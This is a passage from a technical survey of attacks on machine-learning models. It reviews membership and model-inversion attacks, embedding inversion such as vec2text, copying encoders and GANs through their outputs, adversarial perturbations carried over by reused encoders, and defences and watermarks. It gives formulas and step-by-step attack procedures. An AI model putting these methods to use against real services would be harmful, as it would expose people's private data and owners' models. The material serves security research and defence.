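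The gap may exist because a GAN's generator, unlike a diffusion model, never trains directly on the records. But diffusion models also leaked more in a separate membership-attack test, even though the attacker had access to the GANs' discriminators. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Nasr and colleagues identified fewer than 30% of training-set members for the GANs and about 50% for diffusion models.

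Some training images seem to be exposed whichever kind of model trains on them. A group of 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, together reproduced 1,280 training images, and a StyleGAN reproduced 361. The two sets had 244 images in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the training data lowered the diffusion count to 986, so duplication explains only part of the copying.

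An attacker who already has part of a record can use a model to help reconstruct the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of an image and had a diffusion model fill it in 5,000 times. They kept the versions whose denoising error was lowest relative to that of a model that hadn't trained on the image. These versions were much closer to the original when the image had been in the training set.

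### Model inversion with a learned prior

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what a classifier has learned about one of its labels, such as the face of a named person. An encoder trained without labels has none to target, but a classifier built on it does. The simplest attack changes an image's pixels until the classifier gives the chosen label a high probability. On a deep network, this usually produces a meaningless pattern that the classifier still assigns to that label with confidence.

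Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, restrict the search to plausible images. The attacker has the classifier's weights and trains a GAN on public photographs of other people. During this training, an extra term rewards the generator for images that differ in the classifier's own features, since the classifier couldn't otherwise tell the candidates apart. The attacker then searches for the noise vector z that minimises

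L(z) = L_prior(z) + λ × L_id(z)

L_prior(z) = −D(G(z))

L_id(z) = −log C_y(G(z))

The prior loss uses the GAN's discriminator, D, to penalise unrealistic images. The identity loss is low when the classifier gives the target label, y, a high probability, C_y. In this GAN, D returns a raw score instead of a probability, and λ is 100.

Suppose one candidate image has a discriminator score of 3 and a probability of 0.90 for the target person. Its total loss is −3 + 10.5 = 7.5. A second image has a probability of 0.99 but looks so unnatural that it scores −12. Its total loss is 12 + 1.0 = 13.0. The attacker keeps the first, more realistic image because its loss is lower. This works even with a discriminator trained only on public data, so a published discriminator can help an attacker even if it leaks nothing about its own training records.

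Zhang and colleagues attacked face classifiers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, depending on the network under attack, and in 0% of those from the pixel search. When the attacker had a photograph with the centre of the face hidden, the best result rose to 82%, compared with 34% for filling the gap from public data alone. Cutting the number of public identities tenfold lowered the recognition rate by at most 7 percentage points.

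The result can be a convincing picture of the person without matching any training photograph, because L(z) doesn't refer to any particular record. If the classifier has learned that someone has red hair and a narrow face, any realistic image with those traits will have a low loss. The classifier had about 30 photographs of each person, and the reconstruction may combine traits from many of them. Zhang and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the more a classifier relies on the sensitive features to predict the label, the more it leaks through model inversion. Unlike most membership attacks, model inversion therefore doesn't depend on overfitting.

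This also explains why differential privacy did little to stop the attack. On handwritten digits, even when the classifier was trained with ε = 0.1, the attack beat a baseline that used only public data. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but the classifier learns what a digit looks like from thousands of records.

The harm from recovering a typical image depends on what the label represents. Li, Bai and colleagues, in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, point out that a typical image of a person's face identifies that person, while a typical image of a disease may show only what doctors already know. Zhang and colleagues' 71% success on a chest X-ray classifier is therefore less worrying than it sounds, because the classifier's labels were diseases.

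Later attacks are designed to produce varied reconstructions as well as accurate ones. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, search for a distribution of noise vectors for each label instead of a single vector, and report more accurate and diverse reconstructions of faces and chest X-rays. Li and colleagues tested how much of a training set such attacks cover by matching every reconstruction to its nearest training image. Even the strongest existing attack left many training images without a match. The matches also overstate what the attacker recovered, because the nearest image counts as a match no matter how different it is.

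### Reconstructing an input from its features

Feature inversion starts from a feature vector, v, and looks for the input that produced it. An attacker who can query the encoder, f, can run their own images through it and train a decoder, g, to reverse the process:

minimise the average of ‖g(f(x)) − x‖² over the attacker's images x

An attacker with the encoder's weights can instead start from any image and adjust it by gradient descent until ‖f(x) − v‖² is small. A generator can restrict the search to plausible images, as in model inversion.

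*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on images showing that a lot of visual detail survives even in an image classifier's last layer. One method, Vec2Face, rebuilds faces from the features of a recognition system that the attacker can only query. Some developers publish what amounts to a decoder for their features. For example, GH-Feat's features are settings for a StyleGAN generator, so anyone with that generator can turn them back into a close copy of the image.

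Short texts are easier to recover exactly from a feature vector than photographs are. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, and a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits. An uncompressed 224 × 224 colour photograph takes about 1.2 million bits, so the same vector can't preserve every pixel.

Morris and colleagues built vec2text, an attack on text embeddings, the feature vectors that search systems store for each passage. The attacker needs to be able to query the encoder, but doesn't need its weights:

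1. A network trained on millions of texts and their vectors makes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder.
3. A second network receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, keeping the texts whose vectors are closest to the target.

Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly after 50 rounds of revision when the embeddings came from GTR-base, an openly available encoder. Its first guess was never exactly right. In one example, its first guess at a sentence about a German artist had the wrong birth date and birthplace, but the fourth round reproduced the sentence exactly. The attack also recovered 89% of full names from the first 32 tokens of clinical notes. These were fake names that researchers had inserted to protect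 the patients.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
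| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates can't show whether encoders have become easier or harder to invert since 2023, because this attack made fewer corrections and kept only one candidate text per round. The health-related texts were questions and requests, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

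Other attacks need less preparation than vec2text, which was trained on 5 million passages in the Wikipedia experiment. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked examples. The attacker trains a text generator for their own encoder, then learns a linear map that converts the victim's vectors into that encoder's format. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) doesn't require training a new model for every encoder, but it recovers the main meaning more reliably than the exact words. Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), requires no leaked texts. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's encoder to improve the search.

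### Layer depth, pooling and added noise

Each layer of a network computes its output from earlier layers, so the final features can't contain more information about the input than the earlier activations do together. Releasing only the final features therefore limits, in principle, what an attacker could recover, but the results on classifiers' last layers and on vec2text suggest that these features may still reveal much of the input.

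Pooling also discards information. If a feature map has the values 4 and 0 at two positions, its average is 2, and swapping the values gives the same average, so an attacker can't tell from the average where the feature was. But vec2text recovers text from a single vector for the whole text, so pooling doesn't protect short passages. Keeping the vectors separate doesn't protect them either, since *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from BERT's individual token vectors. Longer texts are harder to fit into one vector. On an older OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 61% of 32-token texts exactly but only 8% of texts averaging 81 tokens, though it still got most of the words right in the longer ones.

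Adding random noise to each vector seemed to protect the text without much harm to search. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR-base's vectors. Search quality fell by 2%, while vec2text's BLEU score, which measures overlapping runs of words from 0 to 100, fell from 80 to 10. A tenth as much noise lowered the score only to 72, and ten times as much made the vectors useless for search. However, they had trained the attack on vectors without noise, and they warned that an attacker who prepared for noise might do better.

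*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) develops such an attack for a service that adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. Vec2text corrects each guess using the difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector. Both vectors contain noise, so their difference contains more noise than either one. For vectors of 768 numbers and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical length of the noise is 0.28 in a single vector and 0.39 in the difference. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't.

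The researchers therefore train a denoising network, h, to clean the vectors before inversion. They never receive a clean vector, z, to train it on, so they minimise a quantity that depends only on the noisy vector, y:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² × div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the length of the vector, and div h(y) measures how strongly the network's output reacts to small changes in its input. On average, the whole expression equals the true error, ‖h(y) − z‖². For example, if the network returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and div h(y) is d, which leaves dσ², the expected squared length of the noise. The attacker can estimate σ by sending the same text to the service about ten times and comparing the vectors it returns.

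This raised the BLEU score by about 154% over vec2text on noisy vectors. If vec2text had started from the score of 10 that Morris and colleagues measured, the new score would be about 26, still far below vec2text's score without noise. The attack can be easier when the encoder is public, because the attacker can compute clean vectors, add their own noise and train the denoising network directly on pairs of clean and noisy vectors.

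### Services that store or send features

A company that deletes its customers' messages but keeps the vectors may still hold recoverable text. Sending only vectors to an outside search service may also expose the text, since an operator who can query the encoder can try to invert them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods that suit the original text.

Keeping the encoder private makes inversion harder, because the known attacks require either access to it or some leaked texts with their vectors. But keeping it private is difficult in practice, because many companies use the same few commercial encoders. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also shows how an attacker can use leaked text-vector pairs to train a substitute encoder and avoid querying the real one.

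Training the encoder with differential privacy wouldn't solve this problem, because the encoder receives a customer's message only after training and computes the message's features as accurately as it can.

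## Copying an encoder or generator through its outputs

A feature service has to return accurate vectors to be useful, and an attacker can use those vectors to train a copy of the encoder. Attackers can copy a generator in a similar way, even if the service returns only generated images. Once they have a copy, they can run it without query limits or logs, sell access to it, or use it to prepare attacks on the original.

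### Why feature vectors give so much away

A classifier that returns one of ten labels reveals at most 3.3 bits per query, whereas an encoder may return 512 or 2,048 numbers. Suppose an encoder were a single linear layer, y = Wx, where x has 1,000 entries. After querying it with 1,000 linearly independent vectors, an attacker could solve for every weight in W exactly, however many outputs the layer had. If the service returned only class labels, each answer would show only which side of a boundary the input was on. Real encoders aren't linear, so the attacker has to train an approximate copy, but each answer still provides a target value for every feature.

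Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, first from its output vectors and then from the labels of a classifier built on it. A linear probe on the copy made from vectors classified 75.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 66.9% for the copy made from labels. The gap was much wider on photographs of house numbers, at 69.6% and 38.1%. The labels carried information mainly about the classifier's ten categories, while the vectors also carried information useful for other tasks.

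The attacker's choice of images also matters less with vectors than with labels. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) measured how often classifiers built on the copy and the original gave the same answer for a test image. When the attacker queried a CIFAR-10 model only with photographs of house numbers, the classifiers agreed on 51% of CIFAR-10 test images with vectors and 19% with labels.

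### The attack step by step

The basic attack works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the same source as the target's training data.
2. Send each image x_i to the service and store the vector v_i that it returns.
3. Train a new network, f_copy, to minimise the average distance (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − f_copy(x_i)‖ over the N images.
4. Freeze the new network and use it as an encoder.

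With only a few thousand images, the copy tends to overfit. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, reduce this problem with a second term:

loss = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − f_copy(x_i)‖ + (λ/N) Σ ‖v_i − f_copy(A(x_i))‖

Here A(x_i) is a randomly flipped or recoloured version of the image, and λ is 20. A contrastive encoder gives such versions nearly the same vector as the original image, so the attacker can reuse v_i instead of querying the service again. In a test with 2,500 images and 100 epochs of training, this reduced queries from 252,500 to 2,500 without making the copy less accurate.

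Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, also trains the copy to keep different images apart. If s_i is the copy's vector for one altered version of image i, and t_i is the target's vector for another, the loss for that image is

−log [ e^(sim(s_i, t_i)/τ) / (Σ_k e^(sim(s_i, t_k)/τ) + Σ_{k≠i} e^(sim(s_i, s_k)/τ)) ]

As in contrastive training, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the copy's vector moves toward the target's vector for the same image and away from both networks' vectors for other images. Sha and colleagues compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 encoder, using images from STL-10. Classifiers built on the copies were 50% accurate with the basic attack, 77% with StolenEncoder, 80% with a contrastive loss that Dziedzic and colleagues had used, and 83% with Cont-Steal.

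### How good the copies are

The next table compares classifiers built on the original encoders with classifiers built on the copies.

| Encoder | Attack | Queries | Downstream task | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Dziedzic and colleagues | 9,000 | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| Trained on ImageNet | Same | 50,000 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 35.1% |
| Trained on ImageNet | Same | 250,000 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 57.0% |
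| Trained on ImageNet | Same | 250,000 | Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | StolenEncoder | 2,500 | Traffic signs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| CLIP | StolenEncoder | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Clarifai, a paid service | StolenEncoder | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |

Tests on easy tasks overstate how good the copies are. With 250,000 queries, the copy of the ImageNet encoder nearly matched the original on pictures of clothing but was 14 percentage points behind on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues tested only on digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. An encoder they trained on the same 2,500 images without querying the target still reached 71.4% on traffic signs. The queries therefore added a useful eight points or so, but most of the copy's accuracy did not depend on them.

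Copying still saves a lot of money and computation. Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries, so copying its encoder cost $16. Liu and colleagues spent $931.60 to train and test four classifiers through the same service. They copied CLIP in 54 hours on one graphics processor, while OpenAI used about 256,000 processor-hours to train it.

Cont-Steal's cost is less certain. Sha and colleagues estimate that copying a small encoder costs $11.83, including $10 for 10,000 queries, while training one from scratch costs $58.68. But their published procedure sends newly altered images to the service in every epoch. At the same price per query, 100 epochs with 10,000 images would cost $1,000, unless the attacker altered each image only once and stored the outputs.

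Nearly all these targets were contrastive encoders. Sha and colleagues also attacked a masked autoencoder, which was harder to copy. With STL-10 images as queries, agreement was 62%, compared with 91% for CLIP. This may be because masked training doesn't reward similar vectors for altered versions of an image, which is probably also why EncoderMI failed against such encoders.

### Copying a GAN from its samples

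To copy a GAN, an attacker trains a new GAN on the target's samples, as in LOGAN's black-box attack. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, distinguish between matching the target's output and matching the real data it was trained on. If half of the real photographs show cats but the target produces 60% cats, a perfect copy of the target will also produce 60% cats.

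Hu and Pang measured both with FID, where a lower score means a closer match. Each copy in the table was trained on 50,000 samples from a GAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity faces.

| Target | Target's FID to real faces | Copy's design | Copy's FID to the target | Copy's FID to real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 3.40 | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | 7.60 | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
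| SNGAN | 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |

Every copy was closer to its target than to the real faces, but the weaker design always added errors of its own. Hu and Pang sorted the images into 30 groups and found that the target produced too few of the rarer kinds of face, and the copies produced even fewer.

More samples don't solve this problem, because they reproduce the target's mistakes. Increasing the number of samples from 50,000 to 90,000 lowered the best copy's FID to real faces only from 4.93 to 4.44. Adding 30% of the real photographs in the target's training set helped more, lowering the FID to 3.78, close to the target's 3.40.

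An attacker who has the target's discriminator can use it to filter the samples. By the formula for the best discriminator, D(x) / (1 − D(x)) equals p_real(x) / p_gen(x), so the score indicates which images the generator produces too often or too rarely. Hu and Pang used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts with one sample and replaces it with a new one with probability

min(1, r_new / r_current), where r = D / (1 − D)

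Suppose the current image scores 0.5 and a new one scores 0.2. Their ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the attacker switches to the new image with 25% probability and otherwise keeps another copy of the current one. With a perfect discriminator and enough steps, the images that remain follow the real distribution.

In a simple test with points in 25 clusters, filtering raised the share of generated points near a cluster from 94.2% to 95.6%. It also brought copies closer to the real images, with a clear gain when the target was the weaker SNGAN. But Hu and Pang used 10% of the training set to convert the discriminator's scores into reliable probabilities, and an outsider would rarely have those records. An overfitted discriminator would also give higher scores to samples that resemble its training records, so the copy might contain more information about them.

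A copied generator can also be fine-tuned on new data. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN trained on three million bedroom photographs, then fine-tuned the copy on 168,000 photographs of classrooms. The fine-tuned copy had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a GAN trained from scratch. They did not compare this with pretraining on the bedroom photographs, which are public, so the benefit may come from pretraining in general. Copying would matter more if the original data were private and so unavailable for pretraining.

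### Is a discriminator worth copying?

Discriminators could be worth copying because developers reuse them in classifiers, anomaly detectors and new GANs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) overlooks this reuse when it calls the discriminator an auxiliary component that developers can discard after training.

The discriminator's score alone is a poor basis for a copy. Each query gives the attacker only one number, and because of the null space that Mao and colleagues describe, a copy could match that number without learning the features that make the discriminator useful.

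A service that returns the discriminator's features works like any other encoder service, so the basic attack would apply unchanged. StolenEncoder's shortcut might work less well, because a discriminator isn't trained to give an altered image the same features as the original.

### Limiting, disturbing and detecting queries

Limiting queries works best against attacks on generators. With 10,000 samples, Hu and Pang's SNGAN copy of the PGGAN had FIDs above 10 to both the target and the real faces. But a developer who publishes 50,000 synthetic records has already given an attacker enough samples to make a good copy. Encoders are harder to protect this way because ordinary customers may need more queries than an attacker. Running every image in Liu and colleagues' four datasets through Clarifai takes about 291,000 queries, whereas copying the encoder took 5,000.

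A provider can also make each vector less precise. Liu and colleagues rounded every feature of one encoder to a single decimal place. A customer's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 75.0% to 66.3%, but the copy still reached 75.1%. Training on thousands of vectors averages out much of the rounding error, and the copy returns unrounded features. Keeping only the 50 largest of 512 features also hurt the customer more than the attacker.

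Adding random noise to a model's outputs has had mixed results against copying. Dziedzic and colleagues found that it could lower a copy's accuracy by up to 10% while lowering customers' accuracy by 1% to 2%, but their attacker did not try to adapt. In Sha and colleagues' test, heavy noise reduced the copy's accuracy from 73% to 41% and the original's from 73% to 10%.

Carefully chosen noise can do better. Liu and colleagues tested a method called feature poisoning, which changes each vector slightly, in the way that would most disrupt a copy. They conclude that it protects the encoder only by making it worse for everyone. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, however, moderate poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1%, while the customer's rose slightly, from 80.7% to 82.4%. The copy was then no better than the encoder they had trained without any queries. On another encoder,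 the same amount of poisoning hurt customers about as much as attackers. The test also assumed that the provider knew exactly how the attacker would train the copy.

To make GANs harder to copy, Hu and Pang changed the noise vectors that customers submit. One version takes two submitted vectors and returns images for nine points between them. These images are more alike than independent samples, and their vectors are unusually short. A vector with 512 random entries typically has a length of about 22.6, while the midpoint of two such vectors typically has a length of 16. Copies trained on these images were less faithful to the real data, but the protection weakened as the attacker collected more images. Adding random noise to the images gave steadier protection, though Hu and Pang acknowledge that an attacker may be able to remove the noise.

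Some defences look for suspicious patterns of use. A provider could compare a customer's stored vectors to find altered versions of the same image, which would expose some contrastive attacks. StolenEncoder avoids this check because it sends each image only once. A provider could also add more noise, or charge more, as a customer's queries cover more of the feature space. This assumes that a customer with one task sends similar images while an attacker needs varied ones, which Sha and colleagues' results only partly support. Their copy of CLIP reached 60% agreement when they queried CLIP with pictures of clothing, but 89% with house numbers, which are hardly varied. An attacker could also divide the queries among many accounts.

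Proof-of-work makes customers solve a computational puzzle before each answer, with harder puzzles for unusual queries. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a provider can't easily define "unusual" for a general-purpose encoder, because a legitimate customer might send almost anything. The existing method also uses class probabilities to estimate how much each answer reveals, and an encoder doesn't return them.

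### Watermarks

A watermark may help an owner prove that an encoder was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. Sha and colleagues tested a watermark based on a backdoor, in which a small pattern in the image triggers a known wrong answer. The pattern triggered that answer on 99.8% of images with the original CIFAR-10 encoder, but on 13.0% with the copy and 9.5% with an unmarked encoder. The attacker never sent images containing the pattern, so the copy had little chance to learn the response.

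Dziedzic and colleagues tied their watermark to ordinary features instead. They trained an encoder so that its vectors revealed whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. Copies made with as few as 10,000 queries did significantly better than chance on this rotation test, while an independently trained encoder was right about half the time.

They think an attacker would struggle to remove this mark for less than the cost of training an encoder from scratch. This may be too optimistic, because an attacker who guessed that the mark involved rotation could add random rotations to StolenEncoder's alterations, which would train the copy to ignore rotation without extra queries.

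### Proving ownership through membership

An owner can also check whether a suspect model retains traces of the owner's private training records. This works poorly for copied encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues found a much weaker signal than in classifiers, which they attribute to how heavily encoder training alters images. Sha and colleagues tried a later version of the test that scores a model's similarity to the original encoder, with the original itself scoring 1. A copy scored 0.41 and an unrelated encoder 0.11, but fine-tuning the copy lowered its score to 0.17.

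Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, address a different kind of theft, in which someone obtains a diffusion model's weights and fine-tunes them. The owner keeps part of the training set secret as evidence, for example 5,000 of 50,000 images. A verifier with the suspect model's weights then proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise to each evidence image at 50 random levels, and use the model once at each level to estimate the original image.
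2. Calculate the mean squared error of each estimate, and take the 25th percentile as the image's score.
3. Set a threshold for each image that only a chosen share of non-members, such as 1%, should fall below.
4. Count the images that score below their thresholds, and calculate how likely such a count would be if the model had never trained on them.
5. Compare the scores with those from independent public models, in case the evidence images are easy for any model to reconstruct.

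The test requires the probability of an innocent model giving the same result by chance to be below one in a million. With 5,000 images and a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent model should produce about 50 flags, and roughly 90 would be enough to pass the fourth step. That is 1.8% of the images, and the basic loss test detects a larger share on CIFAR-10 models at the same false-positive rate. Weak evidence about single images adds up, as it does in Hilprecht and colleagues' test on sets of records.

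The small probability covers only chance errors and assumes the thresholds are set correctly. If the real false-positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, a model that wasn't copied would have about 100 flagged images and pass the fourth step, so the comparison with public models is essential. Jiang and colleagues report that their test still works after a thief fine-tunes the model or slightly changes its weights. Unlike a watermark added during training, the test doesn't alter the owner's model or its images.

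The test depends on the same leak that a privacy attacker exploits. Anyone with the weights and a candidate record can calculate the same reconstruction error. A defence that stops the model from memorising its training records, such as strict differential privacy, would also weaken the owner's evidence. The owner may also have to show the evidence to a court, which is a problem if it consists of patients' scans. The owner could reduce the conflict by using harmless images as evidence and applying differential privacy only to the sensitive records.

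## Adversarial inputs and backdoors carried over by reused features

Many developers build on the same few public encoders, so an attacker often doesn't need to copy one. If an encoder produces misleading features for some input, every classifier built on it receives those features. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* traces the problem to the fact that attackers can usually download the pretrained model inside a classifier, even though the classifier itself may be private. They can search for inputs that a legitimate encoder handles badly, or publish their own encoder with hidden behaviour. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) was an early warning about malicious third-party models.

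### Feature collision

Two different inputs collide when an encoder gives them nearly the same features. Suppose a company recognises its employees' faces with a frozen public encoder, f, and a final layer of its own. An outsider has a photograph of themselves, x, and one of an employee, t. They look for an altered photograph, x′, that solves

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here d measures how visibly the photograph has changed, and P is the largest change the attacker will accept. The company's final layer receives only the output of f, so if the features of x′ and t match exactly, the two photographs get the same label, whatever weights the company has trained.

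A photograph can often get the same label as t without matching t's features exactly. Suppose the final layer is linear and gives t a score for the right employee that is 2 points above the score for anyone else. If the distance between any two employees' weight vectors is at most 4, moving the features by a distance r changes that lead by at most 4r. Any photograph whose features lie within 0.5 of t's therefore gets the employee's label.

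Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested this attack on four tasks. Their upstream models were classifiers trained with labels, so the results are mainly of historical interest here. The attacker had the upstream weights and knew which layers the developer had frozen. The researchers kept the changes to the inputs small enough that they couldn't see the difference.

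| Downstream task | Frozen layers | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The tasks also differed in their images, networks and values of P, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. In a more direct test on traffic signs, the attack worked best when it matched features at the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and less well when it matched features at later layers, which fine-tuning had changed.

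Matching features was essential to the attack. When Wang and colleagues instead used a standard attack to make the upstream model choose a wrong label from its own set, fewer than 0.3% of the altered images fooled the downstream models.

An attacker who doesn't know the upstream model may be able to identify it with a few queries. If only the final layer is new, its output before conversion to probabilities is

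S(x) = W f(x) + b

To find out which encoder a classifier reuses, the attacker makes an image for each candidate encoder whose features f(x) are all close to zero. If the classifier was built on that encoder, the weighted features W f(x) are also close to zero, so the output is close to the bias b. The entries of b were much closer to each other than the entries of an ordinary output. Wang and colleagues tested seven classifiers this way and identified the upstream model behind each one, including distinguishing two releases of the same Google model. The method failed on classifiers with more retrained layers.

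### Perturbations from encoders trained without labels

A universal perturbation is one pattern, δ, that causes errors when added to many different images. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, computed such patterns from public encoders without using any downstream data. Their basic attack makes the encoder's first layer respond as strongly as possible:

maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² subject to |δ_i| ≤ 0.05 for every pixel value i

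Here f₁ is the output of the first layer, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The first layer detects edges and textures common to most photographs, and fine-tuning changes it least. A pattern that overwhelms this layer can therefore still work after the later layers have changed.

Wang and colleagues had found that attacks on early layers worked poorly, but their attacker had to imitate another image's edges and textures, whereas Ban and Dong's attacker only had to overwhelm the edge and texture signals.

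An established attack on a ResNet-101 encoder, aimed at the classifier's decisions, caused errors on 95% of ImageNet images before fine-tuning, but only 59% on average across ten downstream tasks afterward. For an attack aimed at the encoder's first layer, the error rate rose from 37% to 67%. So an attack that is weaker on the upstream model can be more dangerous downstream. The images changed along with the weights, so fine-tuning alone may not explain the difference.

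With further improvements, the attack caused an average error rate of 72% on this encoder and 95% on a masked autoencoder. These rates include images that the classifier would have misclassified without the attack. An error rate of 95% leaves hardly any useful accuracy, since random guessing among ten equally common classes is wrong 90% of the time.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, designed a separate change for each image. An image transformer represents an image as a set of vectors, called tokens, and their attack makes these differ as much as possible from the original tokens. For layer k, it minimises

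(1/n) Σ cos(f_k(x)_j, f_k(x′)_j)

where j runs over the n tokens and cos is cosine similarity. The attack tries the first layer and, if the similarity stays too high, searches the later ones for the most vulnerable. No pixel value may change by more than 10/255, or about 0.04.

The next table gives average error rates across ten downstream tasks. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. DINO and its successor DINOv2 train without labels, while AugReg uses labels.

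| Encoder | Universal pattern, full fine-tuning | Universal pattern, LoRA | Per-image attack, full fine-tuning | Per-image attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 94.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| AugReg | 34.4% | 45.6% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

Ban and Dong's universal pattern, which targets the first layer, was very effective against the masked autoencoder and much weaker against the other models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a masked autoencoder relies on its early layers to rebuild the image step by step. DINO was most vulnerable in its middle layers and AugReg in its last layers, neither of which the first-layer attack targets. Both teams reported their best results after trying several settings, so an attacker who can't test against the real target may do worse.

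Masked autoencoders also did badly in a test where the attacker had the fine-tuned weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) fine-tuned encoders to classify ImageNet photographs. Under four attacks, the masked autoencoder's accuracy was 4.5 to 13 percentage points below that of a model trained with labels from the start. The paper attributes this gap to the masked autoencoder's dependence on fine detail, which small pixel changes easily disturb.

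### Fine-tuning as a defence

Training more layers makes the downstream features differ more from those the attacker can compute. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, by an amount that depends on how well the original features suit the new task. The table gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured on these images.

| Task | Final layer trained | Best intermediate choice | All layers trained |
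|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.6% | 98.0% | 75.9% |
| Irises | 88.3% | 88.2% | 81.7% |
| Traffic signs | 62.5% | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Flowers | 43.6% | 92.5% | 95.6% |

For flowers, full fine-tuning improved both accuracy and security. For faces, it reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points because the downstream dataset was small and the upstream model already recognised faces well. The trade-off between accuracy and security is worse with less data. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, training two more layers cut accuracy from 97.7% to 19.1%.

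Full fine-tuning may change the weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network to distinguish ants from bees, following a tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Their attack still succeeded 87% of the time. They attribute this to short training with small updates. The task also had only two labels, so any mistake produced the label the attacker wanted.

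Fine-tuning looks even weaker as a defense against the newer attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the per-image attack caused an average error rate of 93% after full fine-tuning and 95% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore offers little protection against an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail. It may still make a chosen label hard to impose, but they didn't test this. More training can also make the classifier more vulnerable. On one set of photographs, Ban and Dong found that training from epoch 5 to epoch 19 raised ordinary accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered accuracy under attack from 55% to 29%.

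Wang and colleagues also retrained downstream models to keep their features at a minimum distance from the upstream ones. On faces, the attacker's success rate at forcing a chosen label fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. The retraining hid the identity of the upstream model, but the attacker could still make the downstream model give a wrong label 91% of the time.

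Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned DINO on CIFAR-10 with universal patterns, it resisted those patterns but classified only 24% of images correctly under the per-image attack. Training on per-image attacks instead raised this to 88% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 98% to 89%. The masked autoencoder had no such trade-off. Its accuracy was about 96% on ordinary images with either kind of training and at least 94% under both attacks.

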